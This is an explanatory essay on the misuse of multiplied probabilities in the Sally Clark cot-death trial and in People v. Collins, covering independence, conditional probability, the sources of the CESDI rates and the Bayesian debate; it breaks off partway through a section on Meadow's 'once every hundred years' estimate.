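# The Sally Clark case and the multiplication of dependent probabilities in court

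## The case against Sally Clark and the rule for multiplying probabilities

Sally Clark was a solicitor from Cheshire, in north-west England, whose two sons died suddenly as babies, the first in 1996 and the second in 1998. In November 1999 a jury convicted her of murdering both. The jury had heard Professor Sir Roy Meadow, a leading paediatrician, say that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was about 1 in 73 million. Cot death, or sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), is the sudden death of a baby that remains unexplained after investigation. Meadow's figure came from multiplying the chance of one such death by itself, which gives the right answer only if one death makes the other neither more nor less likely. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in January 2003. Teachers of probability, including the Open University, now use the case to warn about multiplying probabilities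 in this way.

### Two deaths, a trial and two appeals

The fullest account of events is the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R v Clark* (2003), which freed Sally Clark. She and her husband Stephen, both solicitors, lived in Wilmslow. Their first child, Christopher, was eleven weeks old when he died on the evening of 13 December 1996, while his father was at an office party. Alan Williams, the pathologist who examined the body, attributed the death to a lower respiratory tract infection. The authorities treated it as a cot death and released the body for cremation, though Williams kept slides from the lungs.

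Clark gave birth to Harry on 29 November 1997, three weeks early but healthy. Because Christopher had died, she had help from the Care of Next Infant (CONI) programme, a British scheme that supports families with a new baby after a sudden infant death. On 26 January 1998, when both parents were at home, Harry became unwell while Stephen Clark was out of the room making up a bottle. The hospital pronounced Harry dead a little over an hour after the call for an ambulance. This time Williams concluded that someone had shaken the child. He then went back to Christopher's slides and changed his mind, deciding that Christopher's death was also unnatural and that there were signs of smothering.

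Police arrested both parents on 23 February 1998 on suspicion of Harry's murder, and arrested Sally Clark in April on suspicion of Christopher's. Only she stood trial, at Chester Crown Court in 1999. The prosecution listed seven similarities between the deaths, which it argued went far beyond coincidence. For instance, the babies were nearly the same age, and Clark had found each lifeless at about half past nine in the evening, shortly after a feed. The list also included signs of earlier abuse and recent injury, but the medical experts disagreed widely about these. On 9 November 1999 the jury convicted Clark on both counts by a majority of 10 to 2.

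Criticism of the 1 in 73 million figure began within weeks. In a *BMJ* editorial, *Conviction by mathematical error?*, Watkins (2000) argued that the figure rested on a serious misunderstanding of probability theory and that the conviction was unsafe, but conceded that nobody could know whether the jury would have acquitted without the figure. Clark's first appeal failed on 2 October 2000. The judges accepted part of the criticism of the statistic but found the case against her "overwhelming", and The Independent reported their view that the jury would still have convicted her without any statistical error.

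A set of laboratory results changed her position. Williams had sent samples from Harry's post mortem for testing, and the laboratory had found the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* in several of them, including the fluid around the brain and spinal cord, which is normally sterile. Williams knew of these results but did not mention them to the lawyers on either side or to the other doctors, and they played no part in the trial or the first appeal. The Independent credits Stephen Clark with finding them after that appeal had failed. The family's lawyers showed them to another pathologist, who thought that infection had probably killed Harry, and then took the case to the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), the public body that examines possible miscarriages of justice. The CCRC sent the case back to the Court of Appeal in 2002, in March according to its own summary, although according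 to the judgment it reached its conclusion on 2 July. The court heard the second appeal on 28 and 29 January 2003, quashed both convictions on the second day and gave its full reasons on 11 April. The prosecution did not seek a retrial.

The Court of Appeal allowed Clark's appeal because the jury had never had the chance to weigh evidence that Harry might have died naturally. It held that this made the verdict on Harry unsafe, and that the verdict on Christopher fell with it. The court said these reasons were enough to decide the appeal. It heard only brief argument about the statistics, but added that with full argument it would "in all probability" have found in them a separate basis for allowing the appeal. In *Meadow v General Medical Council* (2006), a later case about Meadow's own conduct, the Court of Appeal likewise attributed the unsafe verdicts to the Crown's pathologist, who had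 failed to disclose material evidence. The order of events also supports this explanation, since an attack on the statistic had already failed in 2000, when the judges knew nothing of the laboratory results. Many people nonetheless believe that exposing the statistic freed her. *Challenges to court room mental health decision-making in the face of uncertainty*, for example, goes straight from the misread statistic to her exoneration.

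Both expert witnesses later faced the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors. A panel found Meadow guilty of serious professional misconduct in July 2005 and ordered his name off the medical register. The High Court reversed that decision in February 2006, and a majority in the Court of Appeal agreed that he was not guilty of serious professional misconduct. Another panel found Williams guilty of serious professional misconduct in June 2005 but, as the High Court's *Williams v General Medical Council* (2007) records, expressly cleared him of bad faith. Clark had served more than three years of a life sentence when she was released. She died in March 2007, according to *On This Day, 2003*, a notice by MOJO Scotland, a charity that helps victims of miscarriages of justice.

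### What Meadow told the jury

Meadow was an emeritus professor of paediatrics in Leeds, and the prosecution called him mainly to give his medical opinion that neither death was natural. The statistic came from CESDI, a British study of sudden infant deaths between 1993 and 1996. Its report was about to be published, and Meadow was writing the preface. A table in the report gave the rate of SIDS by the mother's age, whether anyone in the household smoked, and whether anyone in it earned a wage. The rate for families with none of the risk factors, such as the Clarks, was 1 in 8,543.

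Counsel asked Meadow whether 1 in 8,543 was the risk of a single SIDS death in a family like the Clarks, and he agreed. When counsel then asked about two deaths, Meadow replied, "You have to multiply 1 in 8,543 times 1 in 8,543," and added that he thought the report gave the result. The exact product is 1 in 72,982,849, or roughly 1 in 73 million. Meadow said that with about 700,000 live births a year in England, Wales and Scotland, chance alone would produce such a pair of deaths "about once every hundred years".

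The figure of a hundred years comes from dividing 73 million by 700,000, which gives 104. This calculation is loose even if one accepts the 73 million. The rate of 1 in 8,543 applied to families without any of the three risk factors, whereas the 700,000 births include every kind of family. The calculation also should not count births, because only a family with at least two children can suffer two deaths. The claim fit poorly with experience too. The Independent reported that, at the first appeal, Clark's lawyers produced evidence from the Foundation for the Study of Infant Deaths that Britain had a double cot death about every 18 months.

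The defence did not object when Meadow gave this evidence. In cross-examination, its barrister presented him with other research that cast doubt on the 1 in 8,543 figure, and Meadow responded with a comparison to betting on the Grand National, an annual British steeplechase. He said the odds against two natural deaths matched the odds against backing a different 80 to 1 outsider each year and winning four years running.

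Four wins at 1 in 80 have a probability of about 1 in 41 million, so Meadow's horse-racing comparison doesn't match the figure he gave, which would take odds of about 91 to 1. The difference hardly matters, since a jury would think either probability hopelessly small. The more serious problem is that the comparison assumes independence, which Meadow needed to show. A bettor may reasonably multiply the probabilities for different horses running in different years because the results have very little to do with one another, but two brothers have the same parents and live in the same home. A juror would also remember the image, and the Court of Appeal later suspected that it may have had a major effect on the jury's thinking, though it accepted that nobody will ever know.

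The jury heard the objection from Professor Berry, a defence witness who specialised in the pathology of sudden infant death and was one of the four editors of the CESDI study. He said that simply squaring the figure was an illegitimate oversimplification. He also drew attention to the report's own qualifications, which the jury could not read because they had the table but not the text around it. According to that text, the figures took no account of other factors that might run in families, and it would be wrong to assume that maltreatment was always the cause of a second death. However, Berry seems to have offered no alternative figure, which would have left the jury with only Meadow's.

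In his summing-up, the judge reminded the jury of Berry's points and warned them that "we do not convict people in these courts on statistics". He added that one SIDS death in a family does not mean that there cannot be another. Both remarks are sound, but Meadow had said that a second death was extremely unlikely, not that it was impossible. A juror could therefore accept both and still believe the figure of 1 in 73 million.

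### The product rule and what squaring leaves out

A probability is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain) that measures how likely an event is. A fair die has six equally likely faces, so the probability of rolling a six is 1/6. When a red die and a blue die are rolled together, there are 36 equally likely results. Only one is a double six, so its probability is 1/36. Multiplying 1/6 by 1/6 gives the same answer, and is correct here because the red die does not affect the blue one.

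A conditional probability is the probability of one event assuming that another has happened. The probability of B given A, written P(B given A), is the share of cases with A in which B also occurs. Two events are independent if learning that one occurred does not change the probability of the other, that is, if P(B given A) equals P(B).

The two dice can also produce dependent events. Let A be a six on the red die. The table pairs A with three events, each of which has a probability of 1/6 on its own.

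| Event B | P(B) | P(B given a red six) | True probability of both | What squaring 1/6 gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The blue die shows a six | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/36 | 1/36 |
| The two dice total 10 or more | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/36 |
| The two dice total 4 or less | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 1/36 |

In the second row, the probability of a total of 10 or more is 1/6, because 6 of the 36 results reach it. Once the red die shows a six, a blue four, five or six is enough, so the probability rises to 1/2. Both events occur in 3 of the 36 results, or 1/12, but squaring 1/6 gives 1/36, which makes the pair look three times rarer than it is. In the third row, a red six makes a low total impossible. The separate probabilities are the same in all three rows, so nobody could tell from them alone which row they came from.

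One formula covers every row:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The probability that events A and B both occur always equals P(A) multiplied by P(B given A). When the events are independent, P(B given A) equals P(B). This gives the product rule, by which the probability that several independent events all occur equals the product of their separate probabilities.

Now let A be the death of a family's first baby from SIDS and B the death of the second from the same cause. The formula multiplies the probability of the first death by the probability of the second in a family that has already lost a child this way. Meadow's figure for the first probability was 1 in 8,543, and he used it again for the second. In symbols, he put P(A) where P(B given A) belongs, which requires two assumptions. One is that a second baby starts out with the same risk as a first, which may be roughly true. The other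 is independence, meaning that the first death does not change the second baby's risk.

The CESDI table before the jury could not supply the missing conditional probability. *A New Visualization for Probabilistic Situations Containing Two Binary Events*, a paper on the teaching of probability, counts sixteen probabilities for any pair of yes-or-no events: four for single events, four for pairs and eight conditional ones. The table gave a probability for a single event. Meadow wanted one for a pair, and calculating it from the first requires a conditional probability.

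The chance of both deaths depends heavily on the second baby's risk after a first SIDS death. To illustrate with invented numbers, if that risk were 1 in 1,000, the chance of both deaths would be about 1 in 8.5 million. If it were 1 in 100, the chance would be 1 in 854,300. If the first death made the second certain, the chance of both would be 1 in 8,543, the same as the chance of one.

The 1 in 8,543 figure already allowed for the mother's age, smoking and lack of a wage. If those were the only things brothers share that affect their risk, then among families alike in all three, a first death would not change the probability of a second, and Meadow's assumption of independence would hold. The CESDI report did not claim that these were the only shared factors, and the Royal Statistical Society's *Statement regarding statistical issues in the Sally Clark case* (2001) objected that unknown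 genetic or environmental factors may well make a second case much more likely.

Still, ignoring dependence cannot be the only problem. *How general is the natural frequency effect?*, another paper on how people handle joint probabilities, recalculates the Clark figures with a higher risk for the second child and still gets a very small number. Even if correct, such a number may be only weak evidence of murder, because two murders by one mother are also rare. The figure was also for two SIDS deaths, but the doctors at the trial largely agreed that Harry's was not a true case of SIDS.

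Anyone who meets a multiplied probability, in court or elsewhere, therefore needs to check where each factor comes from, whether the factors are independent, and how strong any dependence is. They also need to check what question the product answers and how it combines with the other evidence.

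## People v. Collins and the conditions for multiplying in court

In *People v. Collins* (1968), 31 years before Clark's trial, the California Supreme Court overturned a robbery conviction because the prosecutor had multiplied six probabilities to reach a figure of 1 in 12 million. Justice Sullivan wrote the opinion, which is still a staple of American casebooks on evidence. The prosecutor had listed all six factors with their values, so anyone can check them.

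### The robbery and the six factors

On the morning of 18 June 1964, Juanita Brooks was walking home along an alley in San Pedro, a district of Los Angeles, pulling a basket of groceries with her purse on top. Someone pushed her to the ground. She looked up and saw a young blonde woman running away, then found that her purse, which held between $35 and $40, was gone. John Bass, who was watering his lawn at the end of the alley, saw a white woman with a dark blonde ponytail run out and get into a yellow car. The driver was a Black man with a beard and moustache.

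Police arrested Malcolm and Janet Collins, an interracial couple who drove a yellow Lincoln. Janet worked as a housemaid in San Pedro, and her employer testified that Malcolm had picked her up in a light yellow car at about 11:30, roughly the time of the robbery. The next day Malcolm paid $35 in traffic fines, although the couple had very little money. The two gave different accounts of where the money had come from.

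The identification evidence was weaker. Brooks could not identify Janet and had not seen the driver. Bass identified Malcolm at the trial but admitted he had been unsure at a police line-up, when Malcolm had no beard. Malcolm said he had shaved it off on 2 June, more than two weeks before the robbery, though there was also testimony that he had a beard on 19 June. Brooks and Bass both remembered the woman wearing dark clothing, but the defence presented evidence that Janet wore light colours that day.

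To strengthen this part of the case, the prosecutor called a mathematics instructor from a state college, who explained the product rule with an example about dice. Asked whether he could give a probability for a car being yellow, the instructor said that he couldn't. The prosecutor then supplied the numbers himself and told the witness to assume them. Sullivan recorded them in a footnote:

| Characteristic | Probability assigned by the prosecutor |
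|---|---|
| Partly yellow car | 1/10 |
| Man with moustache | 1/4 |
| Girl with ponytail | 1/10 |
| Girl with blonde hair | 1/3 |
| Black man with beard | 1/10 |
| Interracial couple in car | 1/1,000 |

The product is 1 in 12 million, since 10 × 4 × 10 × 3 × 10 × 1,000 = 12,000,000. The prosecutor called his estimates conservative and said that the real chance of another couple having every similarity was "something like one in a billion". He also invited the jurors to use their own numbers. The jury convicted both defendants after five ballots. Only Malcolm appealed, and in March 1968 the court reversed his conviction, with one judge dissenting.

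### The court's objections

The prosecution had offered no evidence for any of its six figures, including the claims that one car in ten was partly yellow and one man in four wore a moustache. Multiplying the figures also multiplies their errors. If each figure were half what it should be, the product would be 64 times too small, and the right answer would be 1 in 187,500.

The Californian judges cited a New Mexico murder case from two years earlier in which an expert had made the same mistake. According to Judge Wood's opinion in *State v. Sneed* (1966), someone using the name Robert Crosset had bought a handgun on the day of the murder, and there was testimony that the defendant, Joe Sneed, had recently used that name elsewhere. Edward Thorp, a professor of mathematics, put the odds at 240 billion to one that Sneed was the buyer. He had multiplied 1 in 30 million for the name, 1 in 8 for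 the buyer's height and colouring, and 1 in 1,000 for a post office box number. But the telephone books Thorp had searched, which listed about 1.29 million names, contained no Crossets, so his figure for the name was largely a guess. The New Mexico court held that mathematical odds cannot be used to identify a defendant while they rest on estimates that nobody has shown to be valid. *Evidence* (1967), a note in the Duke Law Journal, criticized the court for not specifying what safeguards would make such evidence acceptable.

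Sullivan doubted that anyone could collect proper figures for the Collins case, because nobody can tell afterwards which cars and people might have been near the alley. Fairley and Mosteller (1974) were more hopeful. In *A Conversation About Collins*, their dialogue between a lawyer and a statistician, the statistician suggests counting 1,000 cars in the neighbourhood at the same time of day and noting which pairs and triples of traits occur together. Counting combinations directly avoids assuming that the traits are independent. He gives 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 as an example of what such a survey might yield, and even the lower of those probabilities is 120 times the prosecutor's figure.

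The court next considered independence. The instructor had acknowledged that the product rule requires it, but the prosecution did not try to prove it, and some of the traits clearly overlap, since most men with beards also have moustaches. Tribe (1971), in *Trial by Mathematics*, gave an example. If one man in ten is Black and bearded, and one man in four has a moustache, the share of men who are Black with both a beard and a moustache may still be nearly one in ten, whereas multiplication gives one in forty. The dependence ratio is the true joint probability divided by the product of the separate probabilities. It equals 1 when the traits are independent, and in this example it is about 4.

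The interracial couple trait also overlaps with the others, since a white woman with blonde hair and a Black man in the same car are an interracial couple. The prosecutor's six figures cannot all be right if the traits are independent. One couple in 30 would then have both a blonde woman (1/3) and a bearded Black man (1/10). Almost all of those couples would be interracial, but the frequency of interracial couples in the table is only one in 1,000.

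Fairley and Mosteller offered a more charitable reading, in which each factor after the first is a conditional probability and the traits need not be independent. Working from the bottom of the table up, one couple in 1,000 is interracial, one in ten of those includes a bearded Black man, one in three of those includes a blonde woman, and so on. The 1/10 for bearded Black men makes more sense on this reading, because their share of the whole population was probably nearer 1 in 50. But the reading fails for the moustache, because the chance that a bearded man also has a moustache is close to 1, not 1/4. Nothing suggests that the prosecutor meant his figures this way, and he had no evidence for them on either reading.

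The court then pointed out that the calculation assumed the witnesses' descriptions were correct. The woman might have been a light-skinned Black woman with bleached hair, for instance, or the driver might have worn a false beard. Brooks could not say whether the woman had a ponytail, though Bass was certain she did. The chance of such an error can easily exceed the calculated probability of 1 in 12 million. Even a 1 in 20 chance that Bass was wrong about the beard would be 600,000 times larger.

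The prosecutor also chose which traits to count. He left out clothing, the one clear mismatch between Janet and the woman in the alley. Tribe called this danger a "selection effect" and found an extreme case in *State v. Coolidge*, which the New Hampshire courts decided in 1969, after *Collins*. An expert compared particles from a victim's clothing with particles from the defendant's car and clothes, and found 27 matches in 40 comparisons. He put the chance of each match at 1 in 10 and raised that to the 27th power, which gives the chance of 27 matches in 27 attempts. The chance of at least 27 in 40 is billions of times larger, but the court still upheld the use of his evidence.

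The last objection would hold even if the numbers were right, the traits independent and the witnesses reliable. Even then, 1 in 12 million would be the chance that a couple picked at random fits the description. The prosecutor treated it as the chance that the Collinses were innocent, a mistake now known as the prosecutor's fallacy. The probability of their guilt also depends on how many other couples fit. Tribe noted that among 24 million possible couples, we would expect two to fit, and each would then have about a one-half chance of being innocent.

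Crump (2024), in *The New People v. Collins*, argues that the court should not have faulted the mathematics for failing to prove guilt by itself, because no single piece of evidence has to prove a whole case. The criticism is reasonable, since the jury had also heard about the fines and the employer's testimony. But the prosecutor had told the jury that he was giving them mathematical proof of guilt, and Crump accepts that the reversal is defensible.

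### How many other couples would match

In an appendix to the opinion, the court accepted the figure of 1 in 12 million for the sake of argument and asked how likely it was that a second couple also fitted the description. Let p be the chance that a random couple fits, and N the number of couples who might have been at the scene. If couples fit or fail to fit independently of one another, then:

- the chance that none fits is (1 − p)^N
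- the chance that exactly one fits is N × p × (1 − p)^(N − 1)
- the chance that two or more fit is whatever remains.

The witnesses had seen one such couple, so the court ruled out the possibility that none existed. It divided the chance that two or more such couples existed by the chance that at least one did.

With 12 million couples and p at 1 in 12 million, one couple fits on average. The chance that none fits is almost exactly 1/e (e ≈ 2.718), or about 36.8 percent, and the chance that exactly one fits is the same. That leaves 26.4 percent for two or more. The chance of at least one is 63.2 percent, so if at least one couple fits, the chance that another does too is 26.4/63.2, or 41.8 percent. The exact expression is (e − 2)/(e − 1), which the court gave as approximately 41 percent.

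The overlap between beards and moustaches makes the result much worse for the prosecution. If nearly every bearded man has a moustache, the factor of 1/4 for the moustache drops out and the product becomes 1 in 3 million. Among 12 million couples, about four would then be expected to match. Fairley and Mosteller approximate the court's formula as 1 − m/(e^m − 1), where m is the expected number of matching couples. When m is 4, the chance of a second match is about 93 percent.

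| Possible couples | Chance that a random couple fits | Expected matches | Chance of a second match, given one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 1 in 12 million | 1 | 42% |
| 12 million | 1 in 3 million | 4 | 93% |
| 3 million | 1 in 12 million | 0.25 | 12% |
| 250,000 | 1 in 12 million | 0.02 | 1% |
| 250,000 | 1 in 3 million | 0.08 | 4% |

The lower rows show the weakness in the court's argument. Fairley and Mosteller pointed out that the 41 percent figure is right only if there were about 12 million possible couples, and the court had admitted that nobody knew the number. Sullivan wrote that the chance soon passes 40 percent once N reaches several million, but by the court's formula N has to exceed 11 million. California then had fewer than 20 million inhabitants, so 12 million couples is plausible only if the same person can count in several possible pairs, a complication the court mentioned.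 If the robbers came from a small area with 250,000 couples, a second match would be unlikely.

In another respect, the formula favors the prosecution too much, because it assumes only that at least one of the N couples fits the description. The witnesses had seen a particular couple, the robbers, and knowing that the robbers fit doesn't change any other couple's chance of fitting. With 12 million couples, the chance that at least one of the others fits is 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent. Neither 42 nor 63 percent is the probability that the Collinses were innocent, because they might have been the robbers even if a second matching couple existed.

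A sound figure of 1 in 12 million could therefore have been strong evidence in a small enough area. But the prosecutor had no data to support the figure, which is a more damaging objection than anything in the appendix. If the true figure was in the range Fairley and Mosteller used as their example, even 250,000 couples would include between 2.5 and 25 matches on average.

### The argument over Bayes' theorem

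Michael Finkelstein, a lawyer, and William Fairley, the statistician who later wrote with Mosteller, thought courts could use such numbers properly with the right method. As Tribe recounts, their 1970 article *A Bayesian Approach to Identification Evidence* describes a hypothetical case in which a woman is stabbed to death after a violent quarrel with her boyfriend. The knife bears a palm print like his, of a kind that occurs in one case in a thousand. Among 100,000 possible suspects, about 100 would have such a print, so 1 in 1,000 is not the probability that he is innocent. Finkelstein and Fairley proposed that each juror first use the other evidence to estimate the probability that he was the killer. An expert would then show how far the print should change that estimate.

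The expert would use Bayes' theorem, which multiplies the prior odds, meaning the odds before the new evidence is counted, by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the defendant did it than if he did not. A juror who starts with a 25 percent probability of guilt has prior odds of 1 to 3. If the killer was certain to leave a print, and an innocent man's print would match only by coincidence, the likelihood ratio is 1,000. The odds become 1,000 to 3, a probability of 99.7 percent. A juror who starts at 1 percent ends at about 91 percent.

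Tribe, then an assistant professor at Harvard, argued that this would make verdicts less accurate because jurors would give too much weight to whatever could be quantified. He did not object to probability itself, and he rejected the old argument that it cannot apply to past events. He had drafted much of the Collins opinion as a law clerk, though he did not disclose this until 2004.

Tribe's main example was the palm print. Finkelstein and Fairley had left out the possibilities that a guilty man might have worn gloves or wiped the knife, and that someone might have framed an innocent one. If a guilty man has a 10 percent chance of leaving no matching print, and an innocent man has a 10 percent chance of being framed, the likelihood ratio drops from 1,000 to about 9. The juror who started at a 25 percent probability of guilt now ends at 75 percent rather than 99.7. A 10 percent chance of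 a frame-up seems high, but even 1 percent would bring the ratio below 100, and jurors would have no evidence for choosing between these values. This is a strong argument against presenting a single impressive number. However, Tribe needed Bayes' theorem to show how misleading the number was, and he conceded that mathematics is useful for this purpose outside the courtroom.

Bayes' theorem does not remove the problem of dependence either. Tribe imagined a robbery that took fifteen minutes, some time between 3:00 and 3:30 in the morning. Suppose a juror learns that the accused was in a car half a mile away at 3:10, and then that he was there again at 3:20. Either sighting alone makes him more suspect because it puts him close to the crime, but the two together clear him because they leave no fifteen-minute gap in which he could have committed it. A juror who multiplied the prior odds by a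 separate likelihood ratio for each sighting would move towards conviction when the evidence proves innocence. The correct calculation uses the probability of the second sighting given the first, and Tribe doubted that jurors could follow it in a case with many pieces of evidence.

He also objected on moral grounds. A juror who has to state a probability of guilt before hearing the defence can hardly presume innocence in the usual sense. And a jury that convicts at 95 percent openly accepts a 1 in 20 risk of punishing an innocent person. A defender of the method could answer that the risk exists whether or not anyone states it. Tribe agreed that trials inevitably produce some wrongful convictions, but he saw a difference between tolerating mistakes that jurors try to avoid and telling jurors what rate of mistakes is acceptable.

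### How Collins differs from Clark

The prosecutor in Collins multiplied the probabilities of six traits that witnesses had noticed in one couple, whereas Meadow squared the probability of one kind of event that had happened twice. Much of the dependence in Collins is obvious from the descriptions of the traits, since men with beards tend to have moustaches. The description of a cot death doesn't show whether a first in a family makes a second more likely. Finding out requires records of what happened to later children in families that had already had a cot death.

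The two juries also faced different questions. Someone had certainly robbed Juanita Brooks, so the Collins jury needed to know how many other couples could have done it. At Clark's trial the main dispute was whether anyone had killed the boys, so her jury had to weigh two natural deaths against two murders.

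## Where the figure of 1 in 8,543 came from

Meadow took the figure of 1 in 8,543 from the CESDI study, a large and apparently careful piece of research, whereas the prosecutor in Collins made up the numbers he multiplied. But in *Statement of Professor A. P. Dawid*, written for Clark's appeal, the statistics professor Philip Dawid gave several reasons to doubt that the figure was right for her family. Most of them apply even if the figure is not squared.

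### The study and its table

The CESDI researchers set out to record every sudden unexpected death of a baby in five English health regions between February 1993 and March 1996. According to *Changes in background characteristics and risk factors among SIDS infants in England*, a later paper that reuses the data, they missed very few. The regions had nearly 18 million people and about 470,000 live births in that time, and 456 of the babies died suddenly and unexpectedly. Panels of specialists from different fields reviewed the deaths, explained some and classed the other 363 as SIDS.

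The detailed analysis covered 325 of the SIDS deaths. *Bed-Sharing in the Absence of Hazardous Circumstances*, another later paper, describes how researchers visited each bereaved family within a day or two to hear what had happened, and again within two weeks to complete a questionnaire. They also interviewed the parents of 1,300 living babies, four for every baby who had died. Blair, Fleming and colleagues explained in *Babies sleeping with parents* that these babies, the controls, matched the dead baby in age, locality and time of sleep.

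This design is called a case-control study, and it suits rare events because researchers don't need to interview hundreds of thousands of families. It does not give death rates directly, since one baby in five in the sample had died. Dawid could not tell from the report exactly how the researchers had calculated their rates, but the usual method is:

rate for a group = overall rate × (group's share of the deaths ÷ group's share of the controls)

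If a type of family accounts for 10 percent of the controls but 5 percent of the deaths, its death rate is half the overall rate.

Table 3.58 of the published report gives results for three risk factors that the researchers could identify before a birth. Scheurer's *Convicted on Statistics?* reproduces the table from the draft that existed at the time of the trial.

| Families | SIDS deaths per live birth |
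|---|---|
| All families in the study | 1 in 1,303 |
| Somebody in the household smokes | 1 in 737 |
| Nobody smokes | 1 in 5,041 |
| No waged income | 1 in 486 |
| At least one waged income | 1 in 2,088 |
| Mother under 27 and this is not her first child | 1 in 567 |
| Any other mother | 1 in 1,882 |
| None of the three factors | 1 in 8,543 |
| One factor | 1 in 1,616 |
| Two factors | 1 in 596 |
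| All three factors | 1 in 214 |

The rate for families with all three factors was 40 times the rate for families with none. The factor for young mothers never applies to a first baby, so a family can change groups just by having a second. A 22-year-old in a non-smoking household with a wage earner would have a risk of 1 in 8,543 for her first child and 1 in 1,616 for her second. By the table's figures, squaring 1 in 8,543 would therefore be wrong for her. This problem did not affect Clark, who was over 27 at both births.

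### What the table was for

The researchers wanted to help health services find the families at highest risk, direct scarce resources to them and encourage safer habits. Rough rates are good enough for this. A health visitor, the nurse who calls on families with young children, needs to know that a family with all three factors is at far higher risk than a family with none, but it hardly matters to her whether the risk is 40 or 25 times as high.

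The jury never saw the text beside the table, which explained this purpose. The Court of Appeal noted that nothing in the text suggested using the figures to diagnose an unnatural death in an individual case. The warning against assuming maltreatment, which Berry mentioned at the trial, came with advice that doctors faced with another SIDS death in the same family should search carefully for an inherited disorder and investigate the circumstances very thoroughly.

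But the report was partly to blame for what happened. Meadow testified that the report contained the figure of 1 in 73 million, and CAUSEweb's *I was quoting the statistics*, a commentary on his disciplinary case, accepts that he got it there. Dawid also criticised a misleading passage on the risk to a later child after one SIDS death. The passage put this risk at between 1 in 214 and 1 in 8,543, on the grounds that a family's risk factors generally stay the same, and only then mentioned that other familial factors might matter.

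### The number of deaths behind the lowest rate

SIDS is rare in families with none of the three risk factors, so the study can have included only a few such deaths. The report did not give the number. To see how much this might matter, Dawid made up counts, which he called purely speculative, that would produce roughly the published rate. He supposed that 4 of the 325 babies who died and 100 of the 1,300 controls came from families with no risk factor. Those families would then have 1.2 percent of the deaths and 7.7 percent of the controls, so their SIDS rate would be about 0.16 times the overall rate, close to the published ratio of 0.15.

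An estimate based on four deaths is very uncertain. One more death would raise the rate by a quarter, from the published 1 in 8,543 to about 1 in 6,800. Dawid calculated that the true rate could plausibly lie between 0.04 and 0.32 per 1,000 births, or between 1 in 25,000 and 1 in 3,125.

The guess of four deaths was probably too low. *Recurrence rates for sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS)* (Campbell, Hall and colleagues, 2008) used the study's data to estimate that 34 percent of families had none of the factors. At the overall rate, 325 deaths correspond to about 423,000 births, of which about 143,000 would be in such families. At 1 in 8,543, about 17 of those babies would die. With 17 deaths and a matching number of controls, the plausible range for the rate narrows to roughly 0.07 to 0.19 per 1,000.

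Campbell and colleagues calculated the 34 percent by multiplying the shares of families without each factor (51, 81 and 82 percent), which assumes that the three factors are independent. If smoking and unemployment tend to occur in the same households, more than 34 percent of families have none of the factors, and the lowest rate is based on more than 17 deaths. It cannot be based on many more than 43, because the rate for non-smoking households implies only about 43 deaths in all such households. Chance could still have made the published figure wrong by half or more, but these numbers make an error as large as Dawid suggested look less likely.

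The choice of controls may have caused an error in the other direction. Campbell and colleagues pointed out that the controls lived in the same localities as the babies who died, so risk factors may have been more common among them than in the country as a whole. In that case the study underestimated the share of families with no risk factor and overestimated their death rate. If the true share were 55 percent, the most favourable of the three scenarios they tested, the rate would be about 1 in 14,000, which would have helped the prosecution.

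### Choosing the factors from the same data

The researchers measured many characteristics of each family and chose the three that best predicted SIDS. They then used the same 325 deaths to calculate the SIDS rates for families with and without those three characteristics. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) called this double use of data "perilous".

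A characteristic can separate the dead babies from the controls partly by luck. Researchers who pick the characteristics with the widest separation also tend to pick the luckiest ones, so a second study would usually find smaller differences. The same thing happens if someone tosses 20 fair coins 50 times each and keeps the one with the most heads. That coin will typically have landed heads about 63 percent of the time, but only by luck, and we'd expect 25 heads in its next 50 tosses. The cut-off for the mother's age carries the same risk if researchers try several ages and keep whichever separates the two groups best.

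This kind of error tends to exaggerate the differences between groups, making the highest rate too high and the lowest too low, so it probably worked against Clark. Dawid thought the added uncertainty might far exceed the uncertainty from the small number of deaths, but he would have needed the original data to measure it.

That seems too strong for these factors. SIDS was about seven times as common in smoking households as in non-smoking ones, and more than four times as common in households without a wage as in those with one. Chance rarely produces differences that large in a sample of 325 deaths and 1,300 controls. According to Campbell and colleagues, the three factors also appeared in all the study's analyses that considered several factors together. Their links to SIDS are very likely real, but the exact rate for families with none of them is less certain.

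### The Clarks and their group

Even a perfectly measured rate of 1 in 8,543 would be an average over families with different risks. For example, the rate would be about the same if nine families in ten had a risk of 1 in 20,000 and the tenth had a risk of about 1 in 1,400. Nobody could tell from the table which kind of family the Clarks were.

Scheurer goes too far in concluding that nobody could infer anything about the Clarks from the study, on the grounds that it is an "ecological fallacy" to assume that a group's figure is correct for each member. If all we know about a family is that it has none of the three risk factors, the group's rate is a reasonable first estimate of its risk. But much more was known about the Clarks. For example, Harry was born three weeks early and both babies were boys, but the table did not distinguish by sex or length of pregnancy. Dawid more sensibly argued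 that any rate used in court should reflect as many of the family's characteristics as possible, and that leaving some out added an error that would be hard to measure. Such an error could make the estimate too high or too low.

### How squaring enlarges an error

Squaring a rate also squares any error in it, so if the true rate is three times the estimate, the squared figure should be nine times as large. Dawid saw no reason to rule out a rate about three times the published one, and said that squaring it would give about 1 in 9 million instead of 1 in 73 million. (Tripling the rate exactly gives 1 in 8.1 million.)

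Squaring also widens his range. The highest plausible rate is eight times the lowest, but squaring makes the gap 64-fold, from about 1 in 10 million to 1 in 625 million. Even the narrower range based on 17 deaths runs from about 1 in 28 million to 1 in 204 million. Meadow's "1 in 73 million" implies much more precision than these ranges support.

In Collins, the prosecutor multiplied six separate guesses, so a guess that was too high could partly offset one that was too low. Meadow multiplied one estimate by itself, so any error in it entered twice in the same direction and could not cancel.

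Correcting only the rate might not have helped Clark much, since a juror could easily find 1 in 9 million as damning as 1 in 73 million. All these figures also depend on the assumption that one brother's death did not make the other's more likely, which could be a much larger source of error.

### "Once every hundred years"

As the Royal Statistical Society pointed out, Meadow estimated one such pair of deaths a century by applying the low-risk rate to all 700,000 births a year. The CESDI rates show how much this affects the estimate, even if we accept squaring the rate for one death to get the probability of two.

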